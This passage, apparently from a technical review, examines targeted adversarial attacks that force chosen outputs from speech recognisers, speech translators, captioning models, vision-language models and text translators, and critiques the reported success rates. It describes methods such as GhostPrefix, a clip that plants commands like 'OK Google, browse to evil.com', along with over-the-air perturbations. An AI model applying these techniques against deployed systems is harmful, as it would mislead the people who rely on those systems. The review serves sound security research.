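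Whisper was somewhat harder to control. Olivier and Raj attacked nine versions of it, using the same target sentence each time and the extra weight on the first token. They required an exact match and a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB. This ratio compares the total energy of the recording with that of the perturbation, so higher values mean quieter perturbations. The figures are not directly comparable with Carlini and Wagner's peak measure. Olivier and Raj tested only 17 recordings, and the table converts their published percentages into counts.

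| Whisper size | English-only version | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Base | 17 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Small | 14 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Medium | 13 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Large | none exists | 14 of 17 |

With 17 recordings, each one changes a model's success rate by about 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for 9 successes runs from about 31% to 74%, so the sample is too small to rank most of the models. The difference between the two columns is more convincing, because the multilingual version did worse at all four sizes where both exist.

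The average signal-to-noise ratio was 29.5 dB for the medium multilingual model and 26.6 dB for the large one. Both averages would be at least 30 dB if every attack included had met the limit, so either some attacks counted as successes exceeded the noise limit, or the averages include failed attacks.

Later results suggest that Whisper's resistance depended partly on the set-up. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack to four kinds of recogniser, using 100 recordings, each with a different random target. Three versions of Whisper output the exact target for 100%, 92% and 100% of recordings. The longer attacks could have helped, with 4,000 iterations against at most 2,000 in Olivier and Raj's, or the Whisper models' further training on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, or both.

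Pizarro and colleagues then ran the models at a different numerical precision from the one used to build the attacks. Ordinary transcripts barely changed, but many attacks stopped working. The table shows attacks built at 32-bit precision and tested in BF16, a 16-bit format. The last column divides the overall word error rate by the share of failures to give a rough error rate for the failed transcripts alone. "Recurrent" and "Transformer" are two encoder–decoder recognisers.

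| Model | No longer an exact match | Word error rate against the target | Approximate rate among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 83% | 26% | 31% |
| Recurrent | 77% | 34% | 44% |
| Transformer | 57% | 44% | 78% |
| Whisper | 61% | 66% | 108% |

The attack on the CTC model degraded the most by exact match but the least by word error rate, because its failed transcripts still contained most of the target. Whisper's failed transcripts had almost nothing in common with the target, which fits the tendency of early errors in autoregressive models to spread to later words. The published figures do not show whether these Whisper transcripts were new text or the original sentence.

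Changing the precision is a weak defence. When Pizarro and colleagues optimised the attack for all three precisions together, every attack on the CTC models they tested succeeded again.

Some perturbations also transfer between recognisers. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, built 85 perturbations on two recognisers and tested them on twelve others. They scored the results as one minus the word error rate against the target, with a minimum of zero. Of the eight models first trained on unlabelled audio, six scored 50% to 81% and two scored about 20%. The four models without that stage scored 6% to 8%. An average of 50% could mean that half the transcripts matched exactly or that each was half right. Olivier and colleagues also found that two random sentences score 15% to 20% by chance when compared by character.

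Other attacks reuse one perturbation for many recordings. *GhostPrefix* uses a short clip played before the speech. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) also reuses one perturbation, against Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. It still requires the transcript to match the target command exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing.

### One perturbation, several languages

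A speech translation system can translate the same recording into many languages, so an attacker may want the target message in all of them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, attacked two such systems, Seamless and Canary. They chose five hostile target sentences, including "You make me sick" and "Shame on you", and summed the cross-entropy losses for the target's translations into the chosen languages.

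They used twelve recordings in six languages, which gives 60 combinations of recording and target. The table shows how many attacks on the largest Seamless model succeeded with a perturbation optimised for English alone and with one optimised for four languages.

| Output language | Optimised for English | Optimised for English, Mandarin, German and French |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
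| Mandarin | 19 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| German | 27 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| French | 30 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Italian | 14 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Spanish | 22 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

Neither optimisation used Italian or Spanish, yet the success rate rose from 23% to 88% for Italian and from 37% to 92% for Spanish. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's shared representation of meaning across languages. A perturbation that has to work in four languages is then more likely to change the meaning than the wording of one translation.

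The paper calls its method teacher forcing, but its formula feeds the model its own earlier output instead of the target tokens, so an early mistake can distort the loss at later steps.

The team also looked for wordings that the model was more likely to produce. They translated each target back and forth through several languages and used the most frequent result. "Are you insane?" became "Are you crazy?", and "Shame on you" became "You should be ashamed". With the new targets, the output was closer in meaning to what the attackers wanted, especially in languages left out of the optimisation. An attacker who cares only about the meaning can therefore choose a wording that is easier to force.

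That freedom makes exact match unsuitable as a measure of success. Word error rate is also unsuitable, because "you should be ashamed of yourself" has a word error rate of 200% against "shame on you" despite the similar meaning. Liu and colleagues used two language models, one to score how similar the output was in meaning to the target and another to test whether one sentence implied the other. They had ChatGPT write six paraphrases of each target and used the lowest scores among them as the thresholds.

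One odd paraphrase can therefore lower the threshold for every attack on that target. In one set of ten German translations, five counted as successes although the average similarity of all ten was 0.23. Unless some scores were negative, those five averaged at most 0.47. The paper's examples of acceptable paraphrases score higher, with "Have you no shame?" at 0.56 and "You revolt me" at 0.71. So some of the reported successes may be only loosely related to the target.

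The perturbations were also audible, although the paper calls them imperceptible. The attacked recordings scored about 1.4 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality with a scale from about 1 to 4.6. With a perturbation limit ten times smaller, the score rose to 2.3, but the number of successful English translations under the four-language attack fell from 58 to 47.

The team also generated music that the system translates as the target sentence. This method needs no original speech, and the music does not have to resemble any existing recording. When the team optimised the music for one language at a time, 6 to 10 of the 10 targets succeeded, depending on the language.

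### Through a loudspeaker

All the perturbations described so far, apart from a few for music, reached the model as digital files. A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone each alter the sound, and Carlini and Wagner's perturbations no longer worked after these changes. In Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms, neither the 2018 attack nor their own masked version produced an exact match.

They then optimised the perturbation over many randomly generated rooms and tested it in new ones. The exact-match rate rose to 63%, with a word error rate of 14%. Ordinary speech in the same rooms had almost the same word error rate, 15%, but only 31% of its transcripts were error-free. The attack's errors were therefore concentrated in fewer transcripts. Adding the masking reduced the exact-match rate to 50%, and listeners still reported noise in 83% of their judgements.

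Liu and colleagues tested their music in a real room, with the loudspeaker and microphone 50 centimetres apart. Across two models, two recording devices and up to six languages, 56% of 1,200 trials succeeded by their measure of meaning. Each group of 60 trials reused six pieces of music, so this is weaker evidence than 1,200 trials with different pieces would be.

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) returned to exact match as the measure of success and also reported error rates. The attack combined the CTC loss with a masking penalty of weight λ, and simulated the loudspeaker, the microphone, more than 700 rooms and random timing shifts. A portable speaker played the resulting audio and a laptop recorded it.

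| Simulated conditions | λ | Exact match | Phoneme error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0% | 13% | 44% |
| All | 0.15 | 40% | 3% | 9% |
| All except rooms | 0.15 | 0% | 91% | 87% |
| All except timing shifts | 0.15 | 10% | 10% | 24% |

The attacks in the first and third rows both have an exact-match rate of zero, but they differ widely in how many phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, they got right. The attack with all conditions simulated got 87% right even without the masking penalty, while the one without simulated rooms got almost none.

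The three measures differ because a single wrong phoneme makes a word wrong, and a single wrong word makes a sentence wrong. If each phoneme independently has a 13% chance of being wrong, a four-phoneme word is wrong 43% of the time, close to the 44% that Protopopov measured. At that word error rate, a ten-word sentence would almost never be exactly right. At a word error rate of 9%, it would be exactly right 39% of the time.

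Each row comes from a single attack recording played ten times, so 40% means four matches. The masking penalty was meant to make the perturbation quieter, so Protopopov was surprised that it improved the results. Longer optimisation may explain this. The attack started at λ = 0 and raised λ only after the transcript matched in every simulated room, so reaching 0.15 took 11.5 hours instead of one. Protopopov had planned to continue to λ = 1 but stopped because the number of iterations was growing exponentially. Listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise.

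## Fixing some output words and leaving the others free

Often an attacker needs to control only a few words of the output, such as the object named in an image caption or the instruction that opens a transcript. The attacker can fix those words and let the model choose the rest. More outputs then count as success, but the model scores each fixed word based on the words before it, and the attacker no longer knows in advance what all of those words will be.

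Image-captioning models were the first targets. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* introduced Show-and-Fool, an attack on the captioning model Show-and-Tell. In Show-and-Tell, an image-recognition network turns a picture into a list of features, and a recurrent network writes the caption from these features one word at a time.

### A full caption for comparison

Show-and-Fool can force a complete caption, which gives a baseline for its attacks on individual words. For a perturbation z, it minimises

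‖z‖² + c × Σⱼ max(strongest rival's logit − target word's logit, −1)

and uses teacher forcing to compute the logits at each step j. This resembles the margin loss that Carlini and Wagner used on speech, except that a target word keeps contributing until its logit leads by 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as its strongest rival. If the attack fails, it multiplies c by ten and tries again. Once it succeeds, it searches for a smaller c that still works.

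The tests used 1,000 photographs. Each target was a caption that Show-and-Tell had given to another photograph, which ensured that the model could produce it. The attack made the model produce the exact target caption for 95.8% of the photographs.

Similar attacks work on newer models that answer questions about images. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on combinations of five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences. Averaged over the prompts, the attack succeeded for 94% of combinations on LLaVA and for 89% to 90% on Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL. Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL have identical figures for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error. Longer targets were harder to force. Standard projected gradient descent had failed on LLaVA, so the team used an optimiser that adapts its step sizes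 and a smooth formula that keeps the perturbation within its limit.

### Keywords in any position

Show-and-Fool's other mode requires certain keywords to appear somewhere in the caption. For each keyword, it computes the margin loss at every position and keeps only the smallest value:

keyword loss = Σ over keywords of minⱼ max(strongest rival's logit − keyword's logit, −1)

The attack therefore targets each keyword at the position where it is closest to being the highest-scoring word. Cheng and colleagues used the same idea for translation and summarisation in *Seq2Sick*.

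Two keywords can compete for the same position. Suppose the current caption is "a cake on a table" and the attacker wants both "dog" and "cat". The table shows how far each keyword's logit is below the leading word's.

| Keyword | Behind "cake" at position 2 | Behind "table" at position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 6 |
| cat | 3 | 5 |

Both keywords are closest at position 2, so the attack raises both there. Once "dog" leads "cat" by 0.1, the loss is −0.1 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". The total has fallen from 5 to 0, but position 2 holds only one word, so the caption can contain only one of the keywords. The paper calls this keyword collision.

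The attack solves this problem with a mask. When one keyword has the highest logit at a position, the mask replaces every other keyword's loss there with a very large number. In the example, the smallest remaining loss for "cat" is then at position 5, so the attack starts trying to produce "cat" there.

### Predicting the unknown words again

Teacher forcing needs a complete target caption, which a list of keywords does not provide. Show-and-Fool therefore starts with the caption of the unaltered image as the history. After every five optimisation steps, it has the model caption the current altered image and uses that caption as the new history.

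Without this update, the calculation would stop matching the model's actual output. In the example, the attack would keep scoring "cat" after "a cake on a", even though the caption now begins "a dog". "Cat" might rank first after the old words but not after the new ones. Each new prediction makes the history match the output again, at least until another word changes.

The table compares the two modes. The second loss uses log-probabilities instead of logit margins, and the perturbation sizes are averages over successful attacks.

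| Goal | Success, margin loss | Perturbation size | Success, log-probability loss | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full caption | 95.8% | 2.21 | 95.4% | 1.86 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 | 99.2% | 1.31 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 | 96.9% | 2.02 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 | 95.7% | 2.12 |

On average, forcing two or three keywords took larger perturbations than forcing a full caption. The keywords came from the model's captions of other photographs, and forcing keywords never requires a larger perturbation than forcing a caption that contains them. This suggests that the keyword search misses smaller perturbations that would work.

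Many attacks that failed to put all three keywords in the caption still put in some of them. The published percentages are consistent with 29 such failures. With c = 1, 21 of the 29 captions contained at least one keyword. With c = 10,000, all 29 did and 17 contained two, but the average perturbation was about twelve times as large.

### Words in chosen positions

In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) fixed the words at particular positions in the target caption and allowed any word in the others, as in "a ___ surfboard". They treated the free words as hidden variables, which affect the result but have no specified value, and tried two ways of handling them.

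The first method maximises the total probability of all the captions that fit the target. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and three gaps, there are 10¹² ways to fill them, so the method considers only the three most probable words for each gap, which leaves 27. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate how probable each filling is for the current image.
2. Change the image to raise the log-probability of each completed caption, giving more weight to the more probable fillings.

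A high total probability for the captions that fit the target does not guarantee success, because the model outputs only one caption. Suppose five captions that fit have a probability of 0.12 each, and one that doesn't fit has 0.20. The fitting captions total 0.60, but a search for the most probable caption returns the one that doesn't fit.

The second method compares complete captions. It fills the gaps with the model's most likely words to get one complete target, then finds the rival caption with the highest score. A caption's score is its log-probability plus 1 for each fixed word it gets wrong. The method then changes the image to make the target more probable and the rival less probable, and repeats these steps.

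Suppose the completed target has a log-probability of −5, and a rival with two wrong words has −3. The rival's score is −3 + 2 = −1, so the loss is 4. The loss reaches zero when the target's log-probability is 2 higher than the rival's, which makes the target about 7.4 times as probable. The required gap therefore grows with the number of wrong words in the rival. Show-and-Fool's margin compares single words, all scored given the target's earlier words, whereas this loss compares whole captions, each scored given its own earlier words.

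### When free words lower the success rate

Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs with five target captions each. They then made partial targets by freeing one, two or three randomly chosen words in each caption, but kept the first word fixed because it was usually "a". An attack succeeded only if every fixed word appeared in its position.

The table shows the results for Show-and-Tell and for Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioning model that uses the image again at every word.

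| Free words | Show-Attend-and-Tell, summing | Show-Attend-and-Tell, margin | Show-and-Tell, summing | Show-and-Tell, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 98.1% | 44.0% | 49.2% |
| 1 | 91.5% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 84.7% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| 3 | 56.0% | 75.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |

On Show-Attend-and-Tell, each additional freed word lowered the success rate. Results on SCST were similar, with the summing method's success rate falling from 99.2% to 51.8%. On Show-and-Tell, freeing one word raised the rate slightly, but freeing two or three brought it below its starting point.

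Xu and colleagues explain that each free word makes the prediction at its position more uncertain, which affects the fixed words that follow. If the model fills a free position with an unexpected word, the next fixed word may no longer fit.

The explanation is plausible, but it concerns the search for a perturbation. The goal itself became easier, because producing the full caption still counts as a success. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, the attacker could have targeted the original full caption instead of leaving some words free, and succeeded at least 99.3% of the time.

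The way both methods fill the gaps may be part of the problem. As described in the paper, they work from left to right, so the choice of a free word does not take account of the fixed words after it. Suppose the target is "a ___ surfboard" and the model gives these probabilities:

| Filling | Probability after "a" | Probability that "surfboard" comes next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
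| woman | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| white | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0200 |

"White" accounts for 96% of the target's probability. A left-to-right estimate gives it a weight of only 10%, so the summing method mostly optimizes for "surfboard" after "man" or "woman". The margin method picks only "man". An attacker with a complete caption, such as "a white surfboard", avoids this mistake.

Leaving most of the caption free worked better than leaving three words free. When Xu and colleagues fixed only one to three words of each caption, the summing method succeeded on Show-Attend-and-Tell 86% to 89% of the time, with smaller perturbations than for full captions. Whether they fixed one, two or three words made no consistent difference. They suggest that having fewer words to force offsets the greater uncertainty.

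All these rates depend on how heavily the attack penalises large perturbations. For full captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell, making the penalty ten times heavier reduced the summing method's success from 99.3% to 94.0% and the average perturbation from 4.28 to 1.69. Another tenfold increase reduced success to 41.3%. But the penalty doesn't explain why success dropped when some words were left free, because it stayed the same and the perturbations became slightly larger.

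Some attackers supply a complete caption even when they care about only one word. *CAPatch* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a printed patch, worn on a jacket, that is designed to mislead a captioning system. One version aims to replace the whole caption, and another to remove a keyword such as "person". Both versions optimise the patch toward a full target caption, which in the keyword version helps suppress other words. With a patch covering 5% of the image, the keyword attack succeeded 92.4% of the time and the replacement attack 73.1%.

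Specifying a complete target caption doesn't help if the model can't produce it. In a small test of three models, Xu and colleagues could get only Show-Attend-and-Tell to produce a passive sentence, and none of the models produced a sentence with a relative clause. Most of the models' training captions were in the active voice.

### Why later words were harder in Show-and-Tell

Full captions were much harder to force on Show-and-Tell than on the other two models. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Show-and-Tell receiving the image features only at the first step, while the others receive them at every step. In Show-and-Tell, a change to the image can reach the seventh word only through the recurrent network's hidden state, where its influence may fade.

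They predicted that words near the end of the caption would be harder to force. As they expected, success declined across the first seven word positions with both methods, for full captions and for targets with one fixed word.

The trend has other possible causes. In a full caption, one early mistake changes the history for all later words. In a target with one fixed word, a later position has more free words before it, which add the same uncertainty that Xu and colleagues blame for the falling success rates. A breakdown of success by position on Show-Attend-and-Tell would help to separate these causes, but the paper gives one only for Show-and-Tell.

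In Whisper, by contrast, the first token was particularly hard to force. In both models, the preceding target words make later ones easier to force, but only Whisper's decoder can also use the input directly at every step. An attacker who wants to weight some positions more heavily should therefore check how the model uses its input.

The low success rates on Show-and-Tell also depend on the set-up. The summing method forced 71.3% of full captions on the trained copy of the model that Show-and-Fool had attacked, compared with 44.0% on Xu and colleagues' copy. Show-and-Fool forced 65.9% in the same comparison, well below its original 95.8%. The original attack adjusted c for each image, but the comparison used one fixed setting. The comparison also seems to have required a target word to lead by 10,000 instead of 1, so words kept contributing to the loss even after they ranked first.

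### Adding or removing words and preserving the rest

An attacker who wants to change one word and keep the others can use the full desired caption as the target. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* did this by altering an image's colours or textures until the caption matched the target and no longer changed between iterations. It presented this as a proof of concept and gave no success rate for captions.

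Writing out the caption in advance is harder when one perturbation generator has to work on many images. *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal* (2020) trained a network to generate the perturbation, using one loss term to remove chosen words and another to keep the caption accurate about everything else, though the remaining wording may still change. On two captioning models, the attack removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the chosen words while preserving 97.3% and 97.4% of the captioning accuracy.

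In *GhostPrefix*, Liu and colleagues applied this kind of goal to speech. When their reusable clip plays before someone speaks, the transcript should begin with the attacker's phrase and then continue with what the person said. In general terms, training minimises

average over recordings of loss(model output for clip + speech, phrase + normal transcript)

The normal transcript is the model's own output for the speech without the clip, so the attacker doesn't need correct transcripts. Any mistakes in that output count as part of the text to preserve.

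Across 13 speech recognisers, the phrase "Give me a wrong answer" appeared at the start of 97.6% of transcripts. That measure ignores everything after the phrase. Liu and colleagues scored the remainder separately and reported an average word error rate of 0.082, or about one error in every twelve words. Grouping their results by model type shows where the collateral change occurred:

| Models | Phrase at the start | Word error rate on the remainder |
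|---|---|---|
| Five CTC models | 98.0% | 2.9% |
| Two OmniASR models with a language-model decoder | over 99.9% | 2.1% |
| Six Whisper models | 96.4% | 15.1% |

The Whisper models made about one error in every seven words. Feedback from earlier words cannot fully explain this, because the OmniASR models in the second row are also autoregressive and preserved the speech best.

Liu and colleagues argue that the attack controls the opening of the transcript because the decoder relies heavily on the first part of the audio when it produces its first words. But the phrase appeared just as reliably in transcripts from CTC models, which have no such decoder. The clip's position before the speech may be enough to explain the effect.

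A test of shorter clips supports a simpler limit for CTC, which is that the clip needs at least one frame per character. The phrase has 22 characters including spaces, and the CTC model Wav2Vec2 outputs about 50 labels per second, one per frame. At 0.25 seconds, or about 12 frames, both Wav2Vec2 models in the test had a success rate of zero. At 0.5 seconds, or about 25 frames, they reached 7.6% and 89.6%.

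The same test reports a "transcription success rate", apparently the share of transcripts that matched both the phrase and the normal transcript exactly. It was much lower than the success rate for the phrase alone:

| Model and clip length | Phrase at the start | Whole transcript as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 base, 1 second | 94.2% | 46.1% |
| Wav2Vec2 large (self-trained), 1 second | 99.9% | 67.6% |
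| Whisper base, 1 second | 98.7% | 34.6% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo, 1.5 seconds | 98.0% | 51.0% |

The error rates for the Whisper turbo model are hard to reconcile. The main results give 20.8% on the remainder, but this test gives an average of 5.5% for a clip of the same length with the same success rate. Counting the phrase's five correct words would lower the average, but would explain the gap only if the remaining speech averaged fewer than two words.

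GhostPrefix can also replace the whole transcript. Liu and colleagues tested this on eight encoder–decoder models with the target "OK Google, browse to evil.com" and reported an average exact-match rate of 93.4%. On Whisper base, the replacement attack produced exactly the intended transcript 98.7% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the attack that had to preserve the speech.

Replacing the whole transcript is easier here because the attack can make the model output the target and then the end-of-sequence token, so it stops before transcribing the speech. To preserve the transcription, the model has to output all its usual words even though the clip has changed the start of both the audio and the transcript. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the replacement attack used longer clips and allowed a higher peak level. The replacement tests did not include CTC models, which have no end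 token.

Through a loudspeaker, the phrase appeared in 91.5% of transcripts, and the word error rate on the remainder was 2.2%. This error rate is lower than in the digital tests, but the indoor trials used two recordings of speech and the trials in a car used one, so they provide little evidence of how well the attack preserves other speech.

### Stopping within the first few words

An attacker may want to fix only where the output stops. Earlier attacks used a short audio clip to make Whisper output the end-of-sequence token first, which left the transcript empty. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) let the transcript contain a few words before it stopped, hoping that the clip could then be quieter or shorter.

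If pⱼ is the probability of the end token at step j, their attack maximises

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

over the first k steps. The score is high only if the end token is likely at every one of these steps, although the model needs to stop at only one. Suppose k is 2. With p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, sampling from the model would stop it within two steps 99% of the time, and the score is −2.31. With both probabilities at 0.5, it would stop only 75% of the time, but the score is −0.69, which is better. Taking the best position, as Show-and-Fool does for keywords, would come closer to the stated goal.

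The results differed between the two small Whisper models that Wong and Shen tested. Without an attack, the average transcript length was about 123.

| Model | Goal | Empty transcripts | Average length | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | Stop at the first step | 80.4% | 22.4 | 100% |
| Whisper tiny | Stop within a few steps | 97.9% | 2.3 | 99.9% |
| Whisper small | Stop at the first step | 94.8% | 7 | 100% |
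| Whisper small | Stop within a few steps | 22.5% | 69 | 66.5% |

On the tiny model, the relaxed goal produced more completely empty transcripts than the strict one. On the small model, it did much worse.

Another comparison in the paper appears to contain an error. The paper reports that 99.5% of the small model's transcripts were empty under the relaxed attack, yet gives their average length as 123. With 250 test recordings, the one remaining transcript would need a length of about 31,000. For the tiny model, the paper reports no empty transcripts but an average length of 1.8. Swapping the two models' figures for empty transcripts and word error rate removes the contradiction. The relaxed attack would then have made almost all of the tiny model's transcripts empty and left the small model's at about their normal length.

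Wong and Shen also concluded from their graphs that the relaxed attack could work with a clip about half as loud, or with one lasting 0.3 seconds instead of 0.4. They ran most of their experiments only once, and the relaxed attack on the small model had not converged.

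## Keyword attacks on translation and summarisation, and when the output is really wrong

Changes to text are harder to hide than changes to an image or a recording. A pixel or an audio sample can change by an amount too small to notice, but a word can only become another word or a misspelling, and a reader can see either. The edit may also change what the sentence means, in which case the new output may be correct and the attack hasn't exposed a fault in the model.

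### From vectors back to words

The obvious attack adjusts the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, as if they were pixels, until the output contains the keywords. It then replaces each adjusted embedding with the nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues tried this on 100 inputs from Gigaword, a collection of news text, and it failed on all of them.

Real words occupy only scattered points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The adjusted embedding matches no word, and even the nearest word can be far away, so a low loss at the adjusted point is weak evidence of a low loss at that word.

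Their own attack, Seq2Sick, moves back to real words at every iteration instead of once at the end. Each gradient calculation then starts from a sentence the attacker could actually type. With zᵢ as the change to the embedding of word i, it minimises

loss(x + z) + λ₁ × Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖ + λ₂ × Σᵢ (distance from xᵢ + zᵢ to the nearest real word)

The last term discourages the search from entering regions with no words nearby. The middle term, called a group lasso, keeps the number of changed words small. The usual squared penalty favours spreading the change across many words, so nearly every word may be replaced. For example, moving one embedding by a distance of 4 has a squared penalty of 16, while moving four embeddings by 1 each has a squared penalty of 4. Under the group lasso, both options have a penalty of 4. Its optimisation step also resets any word's change to zero if the change is shorter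 than a set threshold.

Cheng and colleagues ran keyword attacks on recurrent models that summarised news sentences and translated English image captions into German. They chose keywords at random from the output vocabulary, excluding common words such as "the", and let them appear anywhere in the output. The attack used a mask to avoid keyword collision, as Show-and-Fool did for captions.

| Goal | Gigaword summaries: success | Words changed | English–German: success | Words changed |
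|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change every position | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

On two other news collections, the attack changed every position of the summary in 84.2% and 85.2% of cases.

Going from one keyword to three more than quadrupled the number of changed words on Gigaword. The captions averaged 11.5 words, so 5.3 changes amount to almost half the sentence. When that much of the input changes, it is harder to argue that the output should have stayed the same.

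### Removing, replacing and inserting a word

Ebrahimi and colleagues edited characters instead of words. They represented each character as a list of zeros with a single one marking which letter it is, and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to that list. The estimated change in loss from replacing an a with a b is the gradient entry for b minus the entry for a, so one backward pass is enough to rank every possible substitution in the sentence. They extended the estimate to insertions, deletions and swaps of neighbouring letters. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the true changes in loss, which is high enough to choose promising edits but not to predict their exact effects.

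To remove a word from the translation, the attack raises the loss on that word and ignores the other words. This took an average of 1.5 to 1.9 character edits, depending on the source language, compared with 5.3 to 7.7 for random edits. These averages include every case in which the word disappeared, whatever happened to the rest of the translation.

Replacing the word with a chosen one succeeded much less often. In one success, misspelling "Feministin" as "FbeminisMin" changed "feminist" to "ruin" and left the rest of the English sentence unchanged. In another, the attack turned "competition" into "throwaway planet", but only by changing the German "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt".

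Attacks with a specific goal revealed differences that untargeted attacks hid. When Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word once with no goal beyond damaging the translation, using gradients to choose the edits gave little advantage over random choice for some kinds of edit. Inserting letters chosen by gradient reduced the French–English model's BLEU score to 4.74, compared with 4.85 for random letters. For letter swaps in German, random edits did slightly more damage.

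Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, returned to whole tokens and tried to insert one keyword into French and German translations. Their attack measures the distance between tokens using a language model's embeddings, which they expected to reflect meaning better than the translation model's own. At every iteration, it updates its target to the output position where the keyword is closest to ranking first.

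The attack also addresses a weakness of projecting to the nearest word after every step. Suppose two words are 1 unit apart and each gradient step moves 0.2 from the first towards the second. If the attack projected after each step, it would always return to the first word. Sadrizadeh and colleagues let the steps accumulate until the nearest words form a sentence that the attack hasn't tried. In this example, the third step reaches 0.6, which is closer to the second word.

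The attacks targeted two transformer translation models, on 1,000 sentences each. One keyword was the word for "war". The others were the model's second, tenth or hundredth most likely token at the position where that token came closest to ranking first.

| Keyword | French, new attack | French, Seq2Sick | German, new attack | German, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "War" | 99.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 27.4% |
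| 2nd most likely | 76.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| 10th most likely | 80.8% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
| 100th most likely | 85.5% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 62.6% |

Sadrizadeh and colleagues' attack succeeded more often when the keyword was the hundredth most likely token than when it was the second, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues' success rate fell more than tenfold between the same two ranks. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the rest of the translation to stay close to the original, while Sadrizadeh and colleagues required only that the keyword appear, in whichever position was easiest. The looser test could explain why success did not fall sharply, but it could not explain why success rose. Less likely keywords required larger changes to the input, and the average similarity between the original and altered French-model inputs fell from 0.91 for the second most likely token to 0.84 for the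 hundredth.

One of their examples shows how a keyword can appear without causing a mistake. The target was "programme", and the input mentioned a "rescue package", which the model had translated as "plan de sauvetage". Changing "bureaucracy" later in the sentence to the fragment "workforc" changed this translation to "programme de sauvetage". The attack met its goal, but the new translation of the phrase is also reasonable. A model's second choice is often a synonym of its first. Seq2Sick had a different problem on the same sentence. It changed "package" to "Programs", which the model correctly translated as "programmes".

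### When a changed input deserves a changed output

"Programmes" is a correct translation of "Programs". The output may also be correct in Seq2Sick's best-known examples, in which Cheng and colleagues made a summariser include the words "police arrest". They published three attacked sentences. In the second summary, "##" stands for a two-digit number.

| Words put into the input | Attacked summary | What the altered input supports |
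|---|---|---|
| "detectives", "apprehended" | north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages | both keywords |
| "nordic detectives" | nordic police arrest ## in congo | "police" |
| "cops cops" | yeltsin stays home after police arrest | "police" |

The first sentence originally said that North Korea was entering its fourth winter of food shortages. After the attack, it began "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". "Police arrest" is a fair summary of "detectives" and "apprehended". The output is nonsense because the input is, and it is hard to say what the model should have written instead.

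The other two summaries contain real errors. The altered sentence about Congo says that detectives had entered a place, and the one about Boris Yeltsin says that he stayed home and had a respiratory infection. Neither sentence mentions an arrest, but both summaries do. Even so, the attack supplied half of the target phrase. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the inserted words tended to occur alongside the keywords in the training data. The success rate counts all three cases equally, although only two of the summaries contain a claim that was absent from the input.

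The translation attack used the same shortcut. It changed "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes" to get "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into a German caption. A correct translation of the new sentence would contain "Hund".

Cheng and colleagues tested whether their attack preserved meaning by running an online sentiment classifier on 500 sentences before and after the attack. The sentiment changed in only 11 of them (2.2%), which they take as proof that almost all kept the same semantic classification. But sentiment is a small part of meaning, and a classifier can give the same label to a sentence about Congolese rebels and one about Nordic detectives. The check shows that the attack seldom made a sentence sound more positive or negative, but not that the original summary was still correct.

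They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. On one news collection, it rose from 102 for the original sentences to 160 for the one-keyword attack and 352 for the two-keyword attack. The more than threefold rise for the two-keyword attack suggests that many of its inputs no longer read like ordinary English, although the paper concludes that the examples keep their original syntactic structure.

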